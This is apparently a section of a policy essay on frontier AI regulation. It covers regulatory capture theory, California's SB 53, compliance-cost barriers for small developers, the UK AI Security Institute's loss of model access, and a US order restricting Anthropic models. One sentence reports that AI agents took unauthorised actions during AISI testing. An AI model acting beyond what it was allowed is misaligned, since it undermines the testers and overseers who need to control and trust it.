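AISI has some of the strongest technical staff of any government body, and it still lost access for a time. Expertise helps a regulator judge the models it receives, but developers don't have to send it any. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. A British law requiring testing would help with models on sale in the UK, but it might not have helped here, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British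 customers.

Dependence could also make a tester too lenient. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warns against superficial scrutiny that clears AI systems too early. An institute that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its report on the last one. AISI has not obviously done so. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Nothing links that criticism to the loss of access a few weeks later.

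### The pause commitment

A company can withdraw its safety commitments as well as its models. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing dangerous capabilities, included commitments to pause under certain conditions. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

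Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because a developer achieves little by pausing alone. The change still matters to governments, since several have used voluntary commitments as the starting point for law. California's SB 53 lets a large developer revise its published safety framework if it publishes any material change and its justification within 30 days. The state can therefore penalize a developer for violating its current framework, but not simply for replacing it with a weaker one.

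### A stricter test for capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies want things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies or barriers to new competitors, and an organised industry can offer politicians the votes and money they want in return. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways had less to fear from truck competition.

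An industry's influence over a rule depends on how the rule's costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million people and gives $20 million a year to each of five companies. Nobody will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company could profitably spend millions to keep the rule. If the same $100 million went to 50,000 companies, each would get $2,000 and most would leave the lobbying to others. Having few developers therefore makes the industry easier to supervise, but also makes it easier for the industry to influence regulators.

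Stigler's theory makes capture look almost inevitable. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a higher standard for alleging it. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. Their standard requires a plausible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry's efforts probably caused a good part of the movement.

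The cases differ in how far they meet that standard.

| Case | Evidence of access or influence | Did a public rule change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak and Clifford | Anthropic hired people with senior government experience | No known change |
| Mythos 5.1 | The company kept a model from AISI, apparently in line with a White House request | No, since testing was already voluntary |
| Pause commitment | Anthropic rewrote its own policy | No |
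| California's SB 813 | Legislators' analysis described Anthropic's ideas for funding evaluators independently | The law still lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess |
| California's SB 53 | Business groups opposed compulsory annual audits | Yes, the final law has no audit duty |

SB 53 is the best candidate. An audit plausibly serves the public, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether companies follow their safety plans. Removing the mandatory audit spared developers expense and scrutiny, so the law moved toward their interests. Business groups openly argued for the change, which meets the requirement of intent.

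But their argument that California had hardly any qualified auditors was partly true, and a poor audit could have given false reassurance. A single amendment also doesn't establish a repeated pattern, and legislators had good reason to send Newsom a lighter bill regardless of lobbying, because he had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier.

The evidence therefore shows that the rule changed and that the industry wanted the change, but not that the industry caused it. Even if it did, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. SB 53 still gives California reports it would not otherwise receive.

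### Keeping competitors out

The opposite accusation is that developers want regulation because it burdens their rivals more. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warns of such a "moat". Mehta similarly writes that compliance can entrench large laboratories when only they can afford it.

Suppose a law requires a safety plan, specialist staff and an annual audit that together cost $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million, which would probably close or sell itself to the larger developer.

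Most frontier laws address this with a threshold. If the duty starts at $500 million in revenue, as many of the American state duties do, the small company pays nothing, while a company just over the threshold pays 4% of its revenue. That may be tolerable, but it discourages growth near the threshold. With a 10% profit margin before compliance costs, a company with $500 million in revenue earns $50 million. Once it has to spend $20 million on compliance, it needs $700 million in revenue to earn the same amount. Unless legislators phase in the duties, the company would be better off staying below the threshold than growing to anything less than that.

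The exemption also fails in less obvious ways:

- The law may have no test of revenue or spending. The EU's compute threshold can cover a laboratory that has sold very little.
- Large customers may demand from small suppliers the same audits the law requires of large ones.
- A company that seriously challenges the leaders will cross the threshold sooner or later, so the exemption protects small companies mainly while they stay small.

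The third problem is less serious than it sounds. A duty to publish and report would add only 2% to the costs of a challenger that already spends $1 billion on a frontier system, and chips are a much larger obstacle. Ferguson's warning is therefore a weak argument against this duty, provided the cost stays in that range.

Licensing delays are a bigger threat to newcomers than to established companies. If approval takes six months, an established company can keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer has to pay salaries with nothing to sell. The newcomer could also lose its lead before its first sale, because competitors are only months behind. Legislators could reduce the harm by setting the regulator firm deadlines, but an understaffed regulator will struggle to meet them.

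Small companies may also build dangerous models, so a sensible compromise is to exempt them from expensive procedures but still require them to report serious incidents. This requirement costs a company little when it has no incidents to report.

### Whether concentration is useful

People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some conclude that concentration is worth using, despite its drawbacks, because it makes supervision possible.

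Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she argues that a handful of firms control the cloud computing, data and labour that large AI systems require, and have influenced what researchers study and what counts as progress. Some of these firms have more economic power than many nations. She writes that, without coordinated global rules, companies have created their own forums for setting standards, which then become the centre of industry governance. On this view, a regulator that relies on these companies would strengthen the power it is supposed to check.

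Some supporters of open-weight models also object on safety grounds. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an open letter arguing that a few closed models create single points of failure, because outsiders can't see how they break. The letter proposes publishing more weights so that many people can find and fix weaknesses. That would spread power, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities, because published weights can't be recalled.

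Myers West still wants effective national enforcement combined with global governance, and describes the technology's direction as open to change. The two conclusions can largely be reconciled if governments supervise existing companies without protecting them from newcomers. Reports, tests and audits mostly meet this condition, since they could continue with thirty developers, though at a higher cost. Licences that limit entry do not meet it, and neither would a broad antitrust exemption for talks between developers.

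AI Now's objection is most persuasive about the methods of supervision. A company that chooses its evaluator, controls the evidence and can end the arrangement has more power than the word "supervision" suggests. But leaving the companies unregulated would not make them smaller. They became dominant mainly because of the cost of computing power, at a time when there were almost no rules written for frontier AI.

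### When the government is the danger

A government with bad intentions could misuse its control over a chokepoint, which Mehta calls the inverse of capture. An authority that received detailed safety reports could use them to watch what companies are building, pressure them to work with intelligence services, require hidden access to their models or punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

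The United States has already acted quickly against one developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all its customers to avoid breaching the order. The government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about a supposed weakness that adversaries might exploit.

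The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of government-approved American organisations. The concern about a weakness may have been justified, but outsiders could hardly judge. American export-control law also exempts such decisions from most of the usual administrative procedures and court review. The proposed FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require officials to justify a stop order at an expedited hearing.

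Foreign governments bear much of the risk but have no say in the decisions. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* uses the June order as an example of how decisions made abroad can change what Britain is able to use. A single letter from Washington would have mattered less if there had been a dozen leading developers in six countries.

Mehta's safeguards include penalties for using safety reports for other purposes and a reporting format that leaves out model weights and users' data. Laboratories and civil society would have seats on an oversight board. Courts could review the most serious decisions, and the powers would expire unless legislators renewed them. Mehta wants these limits in place from the start because companies may voluntarily join a reporting system under one government, and a less friendly government can later inherit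 it.

Most of the safeguards have few drawbacks, but whether the government's powers should expire is a harder choice. An expiry date would force the government to justify those powers again, which is valuable if officials have abused them. But renewal would need 60 votes in the US Senate, so companies that wanted to end supervision would only have to persuade 41 senators to block it.
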